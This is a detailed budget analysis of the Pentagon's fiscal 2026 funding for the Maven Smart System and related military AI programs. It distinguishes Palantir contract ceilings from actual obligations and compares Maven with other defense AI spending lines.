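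Line 0604122D8Z is in the Defense-Wide research account, which funds organizations outside the military services. The Pentagon files it there under "management support", next to test ranges, studies and the administration of small-business research programs. That is an odd category for licenses to software that tens of thousands of people already use, and anyone looking for Maven among the Pentagon's equipment purchases would miss it.

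For fiscal 2026, the Department of War lists $293.6 million for the line from the appropriations act and $275.0 million from the spending plan for P.L. 119-21, the reconciliation law. The $240 million for Mission Command Applications is 42% of the $568.6 million total. If the program used only money from the appropriations act, it would take 82% of that money and leave about $54 million for everything else in the line.

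*JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities*, from HigherGov, which sells data on government budgets and contracts, describes the rest of the line in the fiscal 2025 budget. One project, the Data Integration Layer, takes in data from different systems, converts it and sends it where users need it. Another puts software on classified networks such as those of the Pacific Fleet and develops applications for striking targets that may soon move. The line also pays for the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of events where the military tests its systems and working methods on a global scale. The $240 million doesn't include this work, though MSS users may benefit from it.

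The purpose of the $275.0 million is unclear. It may have been for the Joint Fires Network, a project to connect intelligence about targets with the weapons of all the services. According to HigherGov, the network's 2026 request relied on mandatory money to support a move into the CDAO's budget. The network has its own research lines, but the Pentagon planned only $10.1 million from the reconciliation law for them, so more of its money could be in the JADC2 line. The budget books don't confirm this, but if it is right, much of the $275.0 million was not for MSS.

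The line grew by 38%, from $413.2 million in 2025 to $568.6 million in 2026. The 2025 total combines two entries with the same code in the research book: $141.6 million under system development and $271.6 million under management support. Only the management support entry has money in 2026, so the line appears to more than double if that entry is read alone. The reconciliation law accounts for all of the growth, since the line's annual funding fell by 29%.

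Mission Command Applications, which made up about a quarter of the JADC2 line in 2025, grew much faster. The budget sent to Congress in March 2024 projected $232.7 million for the entire line in 2026, less than the Pentagon later planned for this one project.

At least some of the increase comes from demand by the combatant commands, which run US operations in a region such as the Pacific or in a field such as transport. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the Pentagon had just raised the ceiling of its MSS contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion because these commands in particular were making more use of MSS to direct operations.

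### What the money buys

The Pentagon's description of Mission Command Applications lists several uses for the money, starting with licenses "for Joint Force and Services on multiple networks". The US military keeps information at different classification levels on separate networks, and one headquarters may need MSS on more than one of them. HigherGov's summary of the 2025 budget describes an "enterprise" licensing model, in which a single agreement covers many users so that each command doesn't have to negotiate its own. The Pentagon's description doesn't give the number of licenses or their price.

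The program also pays for engineers, who connect new sources of data to MSS and "digitize workflows". The budget documents describe MSS as combining thousands of data streams. A radar feed and a list of available aircraft come in different formats, so engineers have to write and maintain software that converts them before they can appear on the map. Digitizing a workflow means turning a staff procedure, such as getting approval for a target, into steps in the software. The cost of this work depends on how many sources and procedures the Pentagon adds, so it can rise even when the number of users doesn't.

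Some of the money goes to companies other than Palantir. The program maintains a DevSecOps pipeline, a set of largely automated steps for testing new code, checking its security and installing it. Outside vendors use the pipeline to build applications that run on MSS. The program also pays them to fill gaps in CJADC2, where Palantir's product presumably doesn't do everything the commands want.

The last cost is cloud computing, which tends to grow with use. The number of MSS users about doubled between January and September 2026. The public description doesn't make clear whether the Pentagon pays cloud companies directly or through Palantir.

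Palantir therefore doesn't receive the whole $240 million from this program, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published the company's share. It makes sense to include the other vendors' applications in the cost of Maven, because they are part of what users see in MSS, but not in Palantir's revenue.

### What the program leaves out

The largest unknown is NGA Maven, the image-analysis program whose budget is in a classified annex. Some of that money has probably supported MSS too, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency did part of the work on MSS until the March 2026 memo. Its duties included authorizing MSS and its commercial cloud infrastructure to operate, according to DefenseScoop. The office of the undersecretary of defense for intelligence and security had also taken over some Project Maven duties. The CDAO's public funding for MSS therefore excludes work by at least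 one other agency, and possibly two.

The military services buy MSS licenses through a separate contract, which Palantir said was worth up to $99.8 million over five years. By September 2025 the Pentagon had committed $70.7 million under a single license order on that contract, according to Voidly, which republishes records from USAspending, the government's public spending database. That is 71% of the maximum with most of the five years left, which suggests that the services' demand was well ahead of what the Pentagon expected when it signed the contract.

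In September 2025, the Marine Corps got a service-wide license that gives every Marine access to MSS, from combat units to bases at home, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). The $70.7 million may already include this license. The Army Research Laboratory, which awarded the services' contract, was also a partner in the Marine Corps deal, and the latest change to the $70.7 million order came five days after the Marine Corps announcement. Adding the license to that amount without checking for overlap could count it twice.

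There also seems to be no public figure for any additional wartime spending on MSS. The military was using the system during the campaign against Iran, which could have increased spending on cloud computing, field engineers and licenses. When DefenseScoop asked how the 2026 transfer from the agency to the CDAO differed from the one in 2023, a Pentagon official declined to answer, citing operations security, so a detailed account of wartime spending seems unlikely to appear soon.

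### Orders placed in fiscal 2026

Spending records are a useful check on the budget figures because they show money the Pentagon has committed. The most important record, for the CDAO's own MSS order, shows $270.1 million in obligations to Palantir, with the latest action on 24 March 2026 (Voidly, 2026). The CDAO placed this order under an enterprise agreement that the Army signed in July 2025 and that covers Palantir's commercial products in general (HigherGov). The order therefore does not appear in the records for the original 2024 MSS contract.

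The $270.1 million is about $30 million more than the planned amount for Mission Command Applications, and the program also has other companies to pay. The CDAO may have moved money to MSS from the larger JADC2 line, which had $568.6 million in 2026. Commands or services may also have contributed their own money to the CDAO's order, and some of the funds could be left over from fiscal 2025. The public record of the order doesn't show which budget lines funded it.

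The Pentagon may also have committed more to MSS in fiscal 2025 than it had planned for Mission Command Applications. The first MSS order started at $153 million in May 2024, as Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* reported, and had reached $292.7 million by September 2025, according to Voidly. If the Pentagon committed the first $153 million at once, it added about $140 million over the next 16 months. The fiscal 2025 plan for Mission Command Applications was only a little over $103 million. This is weaker evidence than the 2026 order because part of the $140 million may belong to the last months of fiscal 2024.

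Individual units also place much smaller orders. In January 2026 the Army Sustainment Command, which handles supplies and equipment, ordered up to $3.2 million of MSS services and had committed $1.1 million of that by early May, according to HigherGov. Govly's *Palantir USG Delivery Order for MSS Field Service Support at Fort Knox* lists $188,093 for a company representative to support the Army's Fifth Corps from March to September 2026. These orders add little to the total, but they show that some MSS money is spent through orders largely separate from the CDAO.

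The Navy's spending is harder to classify. The Navy committed $62.7 million in early 2026 for a year of Palantir licenses, according to HigherGov, but the order doesn't list them as MSS licenses, and Palantir also sells the military other software.

| Order | Committed ($ million) | Counted for fiscal 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO, MSS | 270.1 | Yes |
| Army Sustainment Command, MSS | 1.1 | Yes |
| Fifth Corps, MSS field support | 0.2 | Yes |
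| Navy, Palantir licenses | 62.7 | No, product unclear |
| First MSS order, from 2024 | 292.7 | No, committed by September 2025 |
| Services' MSS licenses, from 2024 | 70.7 | No, committed by September 2025 |

The three orders that clearly belong to MSS and to fiscal 2026 total about $271 million, which is a lower bound on what the Pentagon committed to Palantir for MSS that year. Voidly copied the CDAO record in early June, so its copy omits anything the office added later in the fiscal year. The original MSS contract may also have had activity in 2026. HigherGov gives $328.9 million for all orders under that contract since May 2024, about $36 million more than the first order alone, but this running total doesn't show how much of the difference dates from 2026.

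If the Navy's licenses turned out to be for MSS, the lower bound would rise to about $334 million. Maven as a whole has no good upper limit while NGA Maven's budget is classified. For the CDAO's part of Maven, the JADC2 line could have provided at most $568.6 million from 2026 funds, and only if the line's other projects received nothing.

The $271 million is also not the cost of using MSS for twelve months. Some of it may pay for work after fiscal 2026, because the CDAO's new order runs until May 2029. Money from earlier years also paid for some of the use in 2026, because the first MSS order ran until the end of May 2026 and the services' license order until the end of March. The records don't show which of these amounts is larger, so a year's use could cost more or less than $271 million.

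### Maven's share of the $13.4 billion

The $240 million planned for Mission Command Applications is about 1.8% of the $13.4 billion, and the $270.1 million order is 2.0%. Even the entire JADC2 line would be only 4.2%. The $240 million is 20% of the $1.2 billion for software and other technology that autonomous vehicles share.

None of these percentages can be called a true share of the autonomy request, because nothing published shows that the Pentagon counted MSS in it. The descriptions suggest that it didn't. The official breakdown of the $13.4 billion covered only vehicles, while HigherGov's summary of the JADC2 line describes better data and decision-making tools for commanders and doesn't mention uncrewed vehicles. The line could still be among the 348 that Inside Defense found with its word search. If the Pentagon left MSS out, Maven's share of the $13.4 billion is zero.

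DefenseScoop took the $240 million, a planned amount, from budget documents published ten months after the June 2025 briefing, by which time Congress had passed the appropriations act. So even if MSS belonged to the autonomy total, the percentage would compare a later plan for one program with an earlier request for all of them.

The 20% figure is the more misleading of the two because it suggests that Maven receives a fifth of the Pentagon's autonomy software budget, but the $1.2 billion doesn't measure that budget.

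The autonomy request was roughly 50 times the amount the Pentagon is known to have committed to Palantir for MSS in fiscal 2026, but the two sums are separate, so this ratio does not give Maven's share. Maven's budget line, Mission Command Applications, is part of the Defense-Wide research account. The two laws together gave that account $58.6 billion in fiscal 2026, and Mission Command Applications made up about 0.4% of it.

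## Palantir's contract ceilings and why they are not annual spending

Palantir's contracts have made headlines for sums of $480 million, nearly $1.3 billion and $10 billion, all much larger than Maven's budget line. These sums are ceilings, and the Pentagon has ordered far less than any of them allows.

### The Maven contract

The Army signed the MSS contract in late May 2024 on behalf of the CDAO, which pays for the orders. The contract runs for five years, until 28 May 2029, and its original ceiling was $480 million. The contract followed a prototype agreement, and the Pentagon asked only Palantir for a bid. Until then, a limited number of operators had used MSS. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract would open MSS to thousands of users at five combatant commands and on the Joint Staff. Palantir was also to connect other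 companies' AI tools to MSS.

The contract had no fixed amount of funding. According to the Pentagon's announcement, which HigherGov reproduces, "work locations and funding will be determined with each order". The first order, for $153 million, used a little under a third of the ceiling.

In May 2025 the Army raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million, to $1.275 billion, to cover more software licenses, and left the end date unchanged. MSS had more than 20,000 users by then, over twice as many as in January, and officials expected the number to keep growing. An Army official said the higher ceiling would make it quicker to get licenses later and that "no acquisition decisions have been made" (DefenseScoop, *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*, 2025). The Army had allowed for $795 million of purchases without deciding to buy anything, but the headline of Maher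 (2025), *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*, calls the change an increase in "contract spending."

By September 2025, four months after the ceiling was raised, the Pentagon had committed $292.7 million under the contract. That was 23% of the new ceiling and 61% of the old one, so the Pentagon had not yet needed any of the increase. HigherGov also lists $328.9 million, which its breakdown shows is the value of the orders, including $36.2 million of backlog that the Pentagon had not yet committed. The page dates from September 2025, so the extra $36.2 million does not reflect new orders in 2026.

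The Pentagon may never need the increase. In November 2025 the CDAO placed its next large MSS order under a different contract, the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir. According to Voidly's *PALANTIR USG INC* (2026), that order runs until 31 May 2029, three days after the MSS contract ends, which suggests it replaces the rest of the older contract. The Pentagon could still place orders under the MSS contract until it ends. But when Voidly copied the record of that contract's first order in June 2026, the latest change was from September 2025.

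### The Army's $10 billion agreement

On 31 July 2025 the Army signed an enterprise agreement that lets it and other parts of the Pentagon buy Palantir's commercial products for up to ten years, with volume discounts. The agreement consolidates 75 earlier contracts. Palantir was the main contractor on 15 and a subcontractor on 60, according to Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025). Buying directly from Palantir avoids the fees that resellers and other contractors had charged.

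Danielle Moyer, who heads the Army's contracting office at Aberdeen Proving Ground, compared the agreement to an "a la carte menu." The Army can now buy individual products and services at prices it has already negotiated, whereas under the older contracts it often bought a whole package, including tools it didn't expect to use.

Some of the $10 billion covers work that Palantir was already doing under the 75 contracts, so adding those contracts' ceilings to the $10 billion could count the same work twice.

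The U.S. Army (2025) described the $10 billion as "the maximum potential value of the contract, not any specific obligations or commitments". However, Moyer told Breaking Defense that the Army must pay a minimum amount, which she didn't disclose, and can then choose whether to buy more. She said the Army can leave "without any repercussions" if a competitor offers a better deal.

The Pentagon's official contract notice was easier to misread. According to the text that HigherGov reproduces, the agreement takes over existing contracts, and funding depends on each order, as in the MSS contract. But the notice also includes the sentence "The amount of this action is $10,000,000,000", with no mention that this is a maximum, so a hurried reporter could have mistaken it for a purchase.

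Competition could also keep orders below the ceiling. *Smarter Acquisition* (Lynch, 2026) says the Army requires competition for future orders that go beyond the work it consolidated, although officials can still justify buying from a single company. The requirement may make little difference to Maven. According to HigherGov, the Army Sustainment Command bought its MSS services without competition in January 2026 on the grounds that only Palantir could provide them.

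By about the end of 2025, orders under the agreement totaled $414.1 million, or 4% of the ceiling, according to Federal Compass' *CONSOLIDATED ENTERPRISE AGREEMENT FOR PALANTIR USG INC'S COMMERCIAL SOLUTIONS*. The CDAO's Maven Smart System order of 21 November accounted for $252.5 million of this, or 61%, and had grown to $270.1 million by late March 2026. Many of the other orders had no obvious connection to Maven. For example, a $21.2 million order in December was for Army Vantage, which HigherGov describes as a data analytics platform.

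If the Pentagon kept ordering at the pace of those first five months, it would spend almost the whole $10 billion in ten years. But most of the money was in the MSS order, which runs for three and a half years, and the public records don't show how much more the CDAO will add to it. Without that order, the projected ten-year total would be about $3.9 billion. Five months is too short to favor either projection.

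An agreement can also start with no orders. The Department of Homeland Security, which is separate from the Pentagon, signed an agreement with Palantir in 2026. DHS (2026) recorded a total contract value of $1 billion and an obligation of $0.00.

| Contract | Ceiling | Committed | Share of ceiling | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSS contract | $1,275 million | $292.7 million | 23% | September 2025 |
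| Services' MSS licenses | $99.8 million | $70.7 million | 71% | September 2025 |
| Army enterprise agreement | $10,000 million | $414.1 million | 4% | End of 2025 |
| Homeland Security agreement | $1,000 million | $0 | 0% | Signing |

The share of the ceiling used varies so much between contracts that a ceiling is little help in estimating what the Pentagon has bought. The smallest contract in the table is closest to its ceiling.

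### The "$13 billion" headline

Tom's Hardware reported in a March 2026 headline that the "platform's investment grows to $13 billion from $480 million in 2024", but the article's text doesn't support this. It gives the Maven contract's ceiling as $1.3 billion and describes a separate $10 billion Army framework that consolidated existing contracts.

Even adding the $1.3 billion Maven ceiling to the Army's $10 billion agreement gives only $11.3 billion. The headline figure most likely comes from a misplaced decimal point in the $1.3 billion, and the $13.4 billion in the line just below it may have made the mistake harder to notice. A Reuters report from the same month, available on LexisNexis, gives the Maven ceiling as $1.3 billion. A subheading further down also describes growth from "$480 million to $10 billion in 14 months", as if the Army's agreement for all of Palantir's commercial products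 were a later stage of the Maven contract.

Maven's ceiling therefore grew to 2.7 times its original size, while the headline implies 27 times.

From May 2024 to early May 2026, the Pentagon's known commitments to Palantir for MSS came to about $635 million. That includes the first MSS order, the services' licenses, the CDAO's newer order and two small Army orders. The total is 5% of $13 billion and only about half of the correct ceiling, $1.275 billion, so even the correct ceiling should not be called an "investment." The true total is probably higher because the records may miss some orders, but a gap of $12 billion is not plausible, since all orders under the Army agreement had reached only $414.1 million by the end of 2025.

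### What $255 million a year means

Spread evenly over five years, the $1.275 billion ceiling comes to $255 million a year. The budget line that pays for MSS was planned at a little over $240 million in fiscal 2026, about 6% less.

The program's annual budget is a useful check on the headline contract figure. A contract worth up to $1.3 billion over five years would average at most $260 million a year, which is consistent with a program that costs a few hundred million dollars a year. A $13 billion contract over the same period would average $2.6 billion a year, more than ten times the budget line.

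The match doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to spend $255 million each year, or that it used the ceiling to set the budget. During the contract's first year, the ceiling was still $480 million, an average of $96 million a year, but the first order alone was for $153 million. The fiscal 2025 plan for the budget line was a little over $103 million, less than half of the $255 million average, so the average isn't a good guide to spending after fiscal 2026.

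The two figures also cover different purchases, since some of the budget line goes to other companies. The CDAO placed the largest MSS order of fiscal 2026 under the Army agreement, not the contract with the $1.275 billion ceiling. The Army agreement's ceiling averages $1 billion a year, about four times Maven's budget line. Dividing a ceiling by its years can therefore give very different annual figures for the same software, depending on which contract the Pentagon uses.

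### The August 2026 "Funding Palantir" memo

Another Palantir sum is even closer to Maven's 2026 budget line. On 4 August 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg, who had signed the Maven memo in March, issued a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". He told the Pentagon's acquisition chief and comptroller to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's work until the end of March 2027, and to find ways, together with the military services, of paying for April 2027 to December 2028 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*).

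Feinberg wrote in a memo that Palantir was helping the Pentagon and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining critical munitions and "delivery vehicles". The memo didn't name a product or a source of funds, and Defense One (2026) noted that it mentioned no specific contracts.

The similarity between the memo's $244 million and the $240 million for Maven seems to be a coincidence. Feinberg gave the task to the acquisition office and the comptroller, while the CDAO runs MSS. The work on factory delays sounds more like Warp Speed, a Palantir product that connects manufacturers with their suppliers and shows production data. However, *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026) describes MSS as a tool for finding bottlenecks in supply chains and logistics. MSS has some logistics functions, so the memo could cover part of it, but nothing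 published shows that it does.

The $243.9 million is another upper limit, because the wording is "up to," and officials still had to find money that Congress had appropriated. It covers almost eight months, about two in fiscal 2026 and six in fiscal 2027, so it isn't an annual budget. Comparing the whole amount with Maven's 2026 budget line would be wrong even if all of it were for Maven.

A Pentagon official told Vincent that the memo was "standard practice" and that the department issued similar ones for many companies. The official linked the memo to Business Operators for National Defense, a program that brings company executives into the Pentagon to advise on weapons buying and production. But the official wouldn't name another company that had received such a memo through the program, or explain what the money would buy. The claim may well be true, but it can't be checked without an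 example.

### TITAN and ShipOS

Palantir also sells the Pentagon military AI systems outside Maven. The closest in purpose is TITAN, an Army ground station that combines data from sensors in space, in the air and on the ground to find targets for long-range weapons. In September 2026 the Army announced $192 million in orders for eight production systems, an average of $24 million each, according to *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders* (Smith, 2026). Palantir's order was worth $127 million and Anduril's, for hardware and shelter work, $65 million.

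These orders are for particular systems, which the companies are to deliver over 18 months, so they are a much better guide to actual buying than a ceiling is. The Army already had nine prototypes and had paid for their development through a separate agreement with Palantir worth $178.4 million. It expects to place another production order in fiscal 2027. Palantir's share of the September orders is almost half the size of the CDAO's MSS order, so counting TITAN as Maven because both use AI for targeting would substantially raise Maven's total.

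Palantir supplies ShipOS to the Navy to modernize shipbuilding. Vincent calls its approach "Maven-style", but that doesn't make ShipOS part of Maven's budget. Rallies' *Palantir lifts 2025 outlook with $1.18B Q3 revenue, secures $10B Army deal* mentions a $448 million Navy logistics deal, which is probably ShipOS, although the article doesn't name it.

### Palantir's revenue from the US government

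Revenue is a better measure of Palantir's government business than its contract ceilings because it counts what the company has earned. Palantir reported $570 million in US government revenue for October to December 2025, up 66% from a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Palantir delivers strong Q4, sees 2026 US commercial revenue surge ahead* (2026). This was 41% of its total revenue for the quarter.

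Growth then sped up. Fortune (2026) reported that US government revenue for April to June 2026 was 90% higher than a year earlier. Dina (2026), in *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*, reported that Palantir's total revenue in the following quarter was $2.31 billion and that its sales to American companies exceeded its government revenue for the first time. US government revenue for that quarter must therefore have been less than half the total, or under $1.16 billion.

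The government figure also includes agencies outside the Pentagon. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs placed a five-year order worth up to $385 million in September 2025, according to HigherGov. The financial years also differ. Palantir's ends on 31 December, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, and the government's ends three months earlier.

At $570 million a quarter, Palantir's government revenue would total about $2.3 billion a year. That is more than twice the average annual ceiling of its largest Pentagon contract, the Army agreement, which works out to $1 billion a year over ten years. Palantir's government revenue can therefore be far above that average even while the Pentagon has used only a small part of the agreement's total ceiling.

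The published revenue figures don't list Maven separately, but the CDAO's $270.1 million order allows a rough estimate. If Palantir earned that money evenly until the order ends in May 2029, it would earn about $19 million a quarter, or 3% of the US government revenue reported for late 2025. If the money covered only the first year, it would earn about $68 million a quarter, or 12%. Other MSS orders, including the first, which ran until May 2026, would add to both estimates.

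## The Pentagon's other AI spending in 2026

Maven was one of many AI efforts that the Pentagon funded in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon published no AI total for that year, so Maven can only be compared with the other efforts one at a time. Congress set the amounts for some. Others have only a planned amount or a contract ceiling, and a few of the best known, including the GenAI.mil chatbot service, have no separate line in the research budget.

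### AI items in the reconciliation law

AI spending is easiest to find in P.L. 119-21, the July 2025 reconciliation law, because Congress named the purpose of each item. At least six items mention AI. They total $1.419 billion, just under 1% of the $152.3 billion the law provided for the Pentagon.

Four of the six are in a section on low-cost weapons, which ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005* (2025) reproduces. The other two are in the sections on shipbuilding and on efficiency and cybersecurity. The table compares all six, in millions of dollars, with the mandatory request the Department of Defense published the same month.

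| Item | Requested | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and AI in naval shipbuilding | Not listed | 450 |
| "Artificial intelligence ecosystem" | 250 | 250 |
| Cyber Command AI | 500 | 250 |
| Automation and AI for financial audits | Not listed | 200 |
| AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems | 145 | 145 |
| AI at the Test Resource Management Center | Not listed | 124 |
| Total | 895 | 1,419 |

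ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists $1,219 million for AI in the low-cost weapons section alone. That total seems to be a mistake, because the five items in its summary add up to $1,019 million. The law doesn't mention AI in one of the five, a $250 million digital test environment. Without it, the section's AI items come to $769 million.

The Pentagon's spending plan, the Department of War's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan*, puts all of this money in 2026. Breaking Defense's *Reconciliation revealed* (2026) notes that the Pentagon gave little explanation for using all of it in one year when the law allowed five. The plan's tables assign the full amounts to 2026, but its introduction says the Pentagon is "working to accelerate execution into FY 2026" where it can do so without losing effectiveness, and some of the descriptions mention work in 2027, so the amounts are targets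 for 2026.

This money is easy to overlook in the tables that accompany the annual appropriations act. The Senate Appropriations Committee put it in a separate "Mandatory" column and bracketed the amounts that the Pentagon had not yet assigned to budget lines in a plan sent to Congress.

The largest of the six items, at $450 million, is for shipbuilding. The Navy plans a single digital system to connect shipyards, suppliers and maintenance work. Its AI tools are meant to predict when equipment will need repair, improve the assembly of ships from modules, forecast demand for materials and help plan the workforce. The system sounds very much like ShipOS, Palantir's shipbuilding software, and the amount is close to the $448 million Navy deal that is probably for ShipOS. The plan doesn't name Palantir, but if the system is ShipOS, the law's largest AI item pays for another Palantir product.

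Cyber Command, which runs the US military's operations on computer networks, has three very different AI figures for fiscal 2026. Its annual request included $5 million to start an AI project, out of a $1.3 billion research plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget*. The mandatory request was for $500 million, of which Congress provided $250 million. That $250 million is probably in a line called Cyber Operations Technology Support, which was to receive $776.4 million from the reconciliation law, but the budget books don't show the AI money separately.

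The law's $145 million is for AI in naval systems and in one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode. The Pentagon requested another $50 million under munitions for one-way attack drones "with advanced autonomy". That item could include AI too, but its name suggests that it also covers the drones themselves.

The Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges, has $124 million for AI. A $174 million item for a proving ground for autonomous systems includes another $90.1 million for test instruments, support for experiments, and software tools to evaluate autonomy and AI. The plan doesn't list the cost of the AI tools.

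The $200 million for audit automation that the senior defense official mentioned at the June 2025 briefing became law in section 20006, according to ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20006* (2025).

The $1,419 million is a rough measure of the law's AI spending. It leaves out AI funded under items with other names, such as a $148.6 million 5G project that includes AI to manage networks. It also includes some work that isn't AI, such as autonomy in the shipbuilding item and ordinary automation in the audit item.

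### The command-and-control money in the same law

The Pentagon also planned to spend about $400 million on advanced command-and-control tools for the combatant commands and the military departments, according to Federal News Network's *DoD plans to spend entire $152 billion from reconciliation bill* (2026). This item doesn't mention AI, but it may matter more to Maven than any of the six, because MSS is this kind of tool and these commands already use it. The item's description is classified, so the public plan doesn't show whether any of the money is for MSS.

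The JADC2 line, which contains Maven's project, was to receive $275.0 million from the reconciliation law. The Joint Fires Network is a less likely use for that money than it first appears, because the law also funds the network elsewhere. Besides the $10.1 million in the network's Defense-Wide line, the Department of War's research book lists $311.4 million from the law for the network under the Air Force and $35.9 million under the Marine Corps.

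The network's own lines were to receive a total of $357.4 million, which is most of a separate $400 million item in the law for the network and related work. That leaves at most $42.6 million, too little to account for the $275.0 million. The item for command-and-control tools is a more likely source. If the money did come from that item, part of Maven's 2026 funding may have come from the reconciliation law.

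### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a small office that works with US special operations forces to test and evaluate drones and other systems. Its 2026 funding was $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

The research book lists the same amount. Adding up its subtotals shows that all of it came from the reconciliation law, so the annual appropriations act provided nothing for the group's research line.

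The group may have had more than $225.9 million. The law provides $500 million to prevent delays in delivering "attritable" autonomous systems, which are cheap enough for the military to accept losing, and the spending plan assigns this money to the group's initiatives. The $225.9 million is probably part of it, and the other $274.1 million could be in purchasing accounts or in research lines that don't carry the group's name.

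Neither amount is a good measure of spending on AI software. The group aims to speed up the development and use of inexpensive autonomous systems, so a large share of the money could go to the vehicles.

### The CDAO's other budget lines

Alpha-1 Development Activities, an AI budget line under the CDAO, is larger than the whole JADC2 line. It was to receive $645.9 million in 2026, with $395.9 million from the appropriations act and $250.0 million from the reconciliation law, up from $48.5 million in 2025.

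The research book gives only the Alpha-1 line's name and amounts, and the name gives little idea of the work. Alpha-1's $250.0 million in mandatory money likely comes from the reconciliation law's item for the "artificial intelligence ecosystem." The law has four items of exactly $250 million for AI or other computing work, and the other three seem to belong elsewhere. The quantum computing item matches an amount in DARPA's budget, the digital test environment item matches one in a line for connecting test sites, and Cyber Command has its own lines. If the ecosystem item is the source, adding it to the Alpha-1 total would count $250 million twice.

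The CDAO's line for demonstration and validation work fell from $330.3 million in 2025 to $14.1 million in 2026, and two smaller CDAO lines worth $19.2 million together received nothing. The Pentagon may have moved the work to a new line, Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities, which has $387.2 million in 2026, though the book doesn't identify the office that runs it.

Some of Alpha-1's growth could also come from work transferred from the shrinking lines. Together, Alpha-1 and the three other CDAO lines grew by 66%, from $398.1 million to $659.9 million, which is much less than Alpha-1's thirteenfold increase.

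### Research at DARPA and in the military services

DARPA was to receive $4,788.5 million for research in 2026. None of the budget lines for this money has AI in its name. They have broad titles, such as "Access and Awareness" and "Warfighting Performance", that could cover AI and much else. Finding the AI spending would take a word search of project descriptions, like the one Konaev and colleagues did.

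At least $350 million of DARPA's $467.0 million from the reconciliation law seems to be for subjects other than AI, because amounts within it match the $250 million for judging progress in quantum computing and the $100 million for research on treating casualties.

The Army is more explicit, with three lines for AI and machine learning:

| Army research line | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) |
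|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 9.9 | 17.0 |
| Applied research | 17.1 | 13.7 |
| Advanced technology | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| Total | 52.0 | 68.2 |

The Navy has $29.3 million for undersea AI and machine learning. The Air Force and Space Force have no research lines with AI in their names, although the Air Force is paying for software to fly its Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Across all the services, the lines with AI in their names total $97.6 million.

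The services must be spending far more than $97.6 million on AI research, because the four budget lines in that total can't cover the hundreds of AI research projects in the Pentagon's 2021 inventory. The figure is useful as a minimum, since the Pentagon itself labeled the money as AI spending.

### Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a six-page AI strategy. It was one of three memos on AI, data and innovation issued that day, and Hegseth gave a speech on the subject three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes it as the third such strategy in four years.

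The Department of War's strategy (2026) calls for an "AI-first" military and sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each was to have a single leader, report progress monthly and give a first demonstration within six months.

Three of the projects are for fighting. Swarm Forge is a competition that pairs elite military units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network is meant to develop AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Ender's Foundry is meant to build AI simulations of combat.

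Two of the projects are for intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence about an enemy's equipment into new weapons in "hours not years". Project Grant concerns deterrence, but the strategy describes it so abstractly that it is hard to tell what would be built. The last two projects are for everyday work. GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents is meant to develop AI agents for office processes.

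The strategy gives no amount for any of them. It lists three funding sources: existing program funding, the reconciliation law, and a "Joint Acceleration Reserve". The reserve appears to be money that the Pentagon's leaders hold back from other programs and can redirect. The strategy also promises "substantial resources" for computing power, without giving a figure.

None of the seven projects has a line under its own name in the research book published that April, partly because of timing. The administration had sent Congress its 2026 request in mid-2025, about half a year before the strategy, and the appropriations act became law less than four weeks after the strategy. The Pentagon had to start the projects with money already budgeted for something else.

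Some projects do resemble programs that have identifiable funding:

- Swarm Forge overlaps in purpose with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.
- Agent Network is close to MSS, which also takes users from planning to a strike, so the JADC2 line would be a natural place for its money.
- GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents could belong under Alpha-1 or Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities.

These budget lines and the projects have similar purposes, but the public documents don't show that money from any of the lines went to the projects. For example, it would be a guess to treat the $225.9 million for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group as Swarm Forge's budget.

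The strategy could also change funding during the year, because it makes data on use and military impact the main basis for deciding which AI tools receive more money and which the Pentagon drops. Each military department, combatant command and defense agency had to name at least three more AI projects within 30 days. The Pentagon may therefore have started dozens of projects in fiscal 2026 that aren't listed in that year's budget.

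### GenAI.mil and the agreements with AI companies

GenAI.mil may be the Pentagon's most widely used AI service. Under the strategy, it is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models at all classification levels. Its suppliers include Google and xAI, according to DefenseMirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy*.

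The strategy doesn't give the service's price per user, so the number of users alone doesn't show which program is larger. If the Pentagon paid a hypothetical $10 a month for each of three million people, the service would cost $360 million a year, 50% more than Maven's planned budget. At a hypothetical $1 a month, it would cost $36 million a year. The money may also be in operation and maintenance accounts, outside the research budget.

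In July 2025 the CDAO announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The combined $800 million is a ceiling, not an amount for fiscal 2026.

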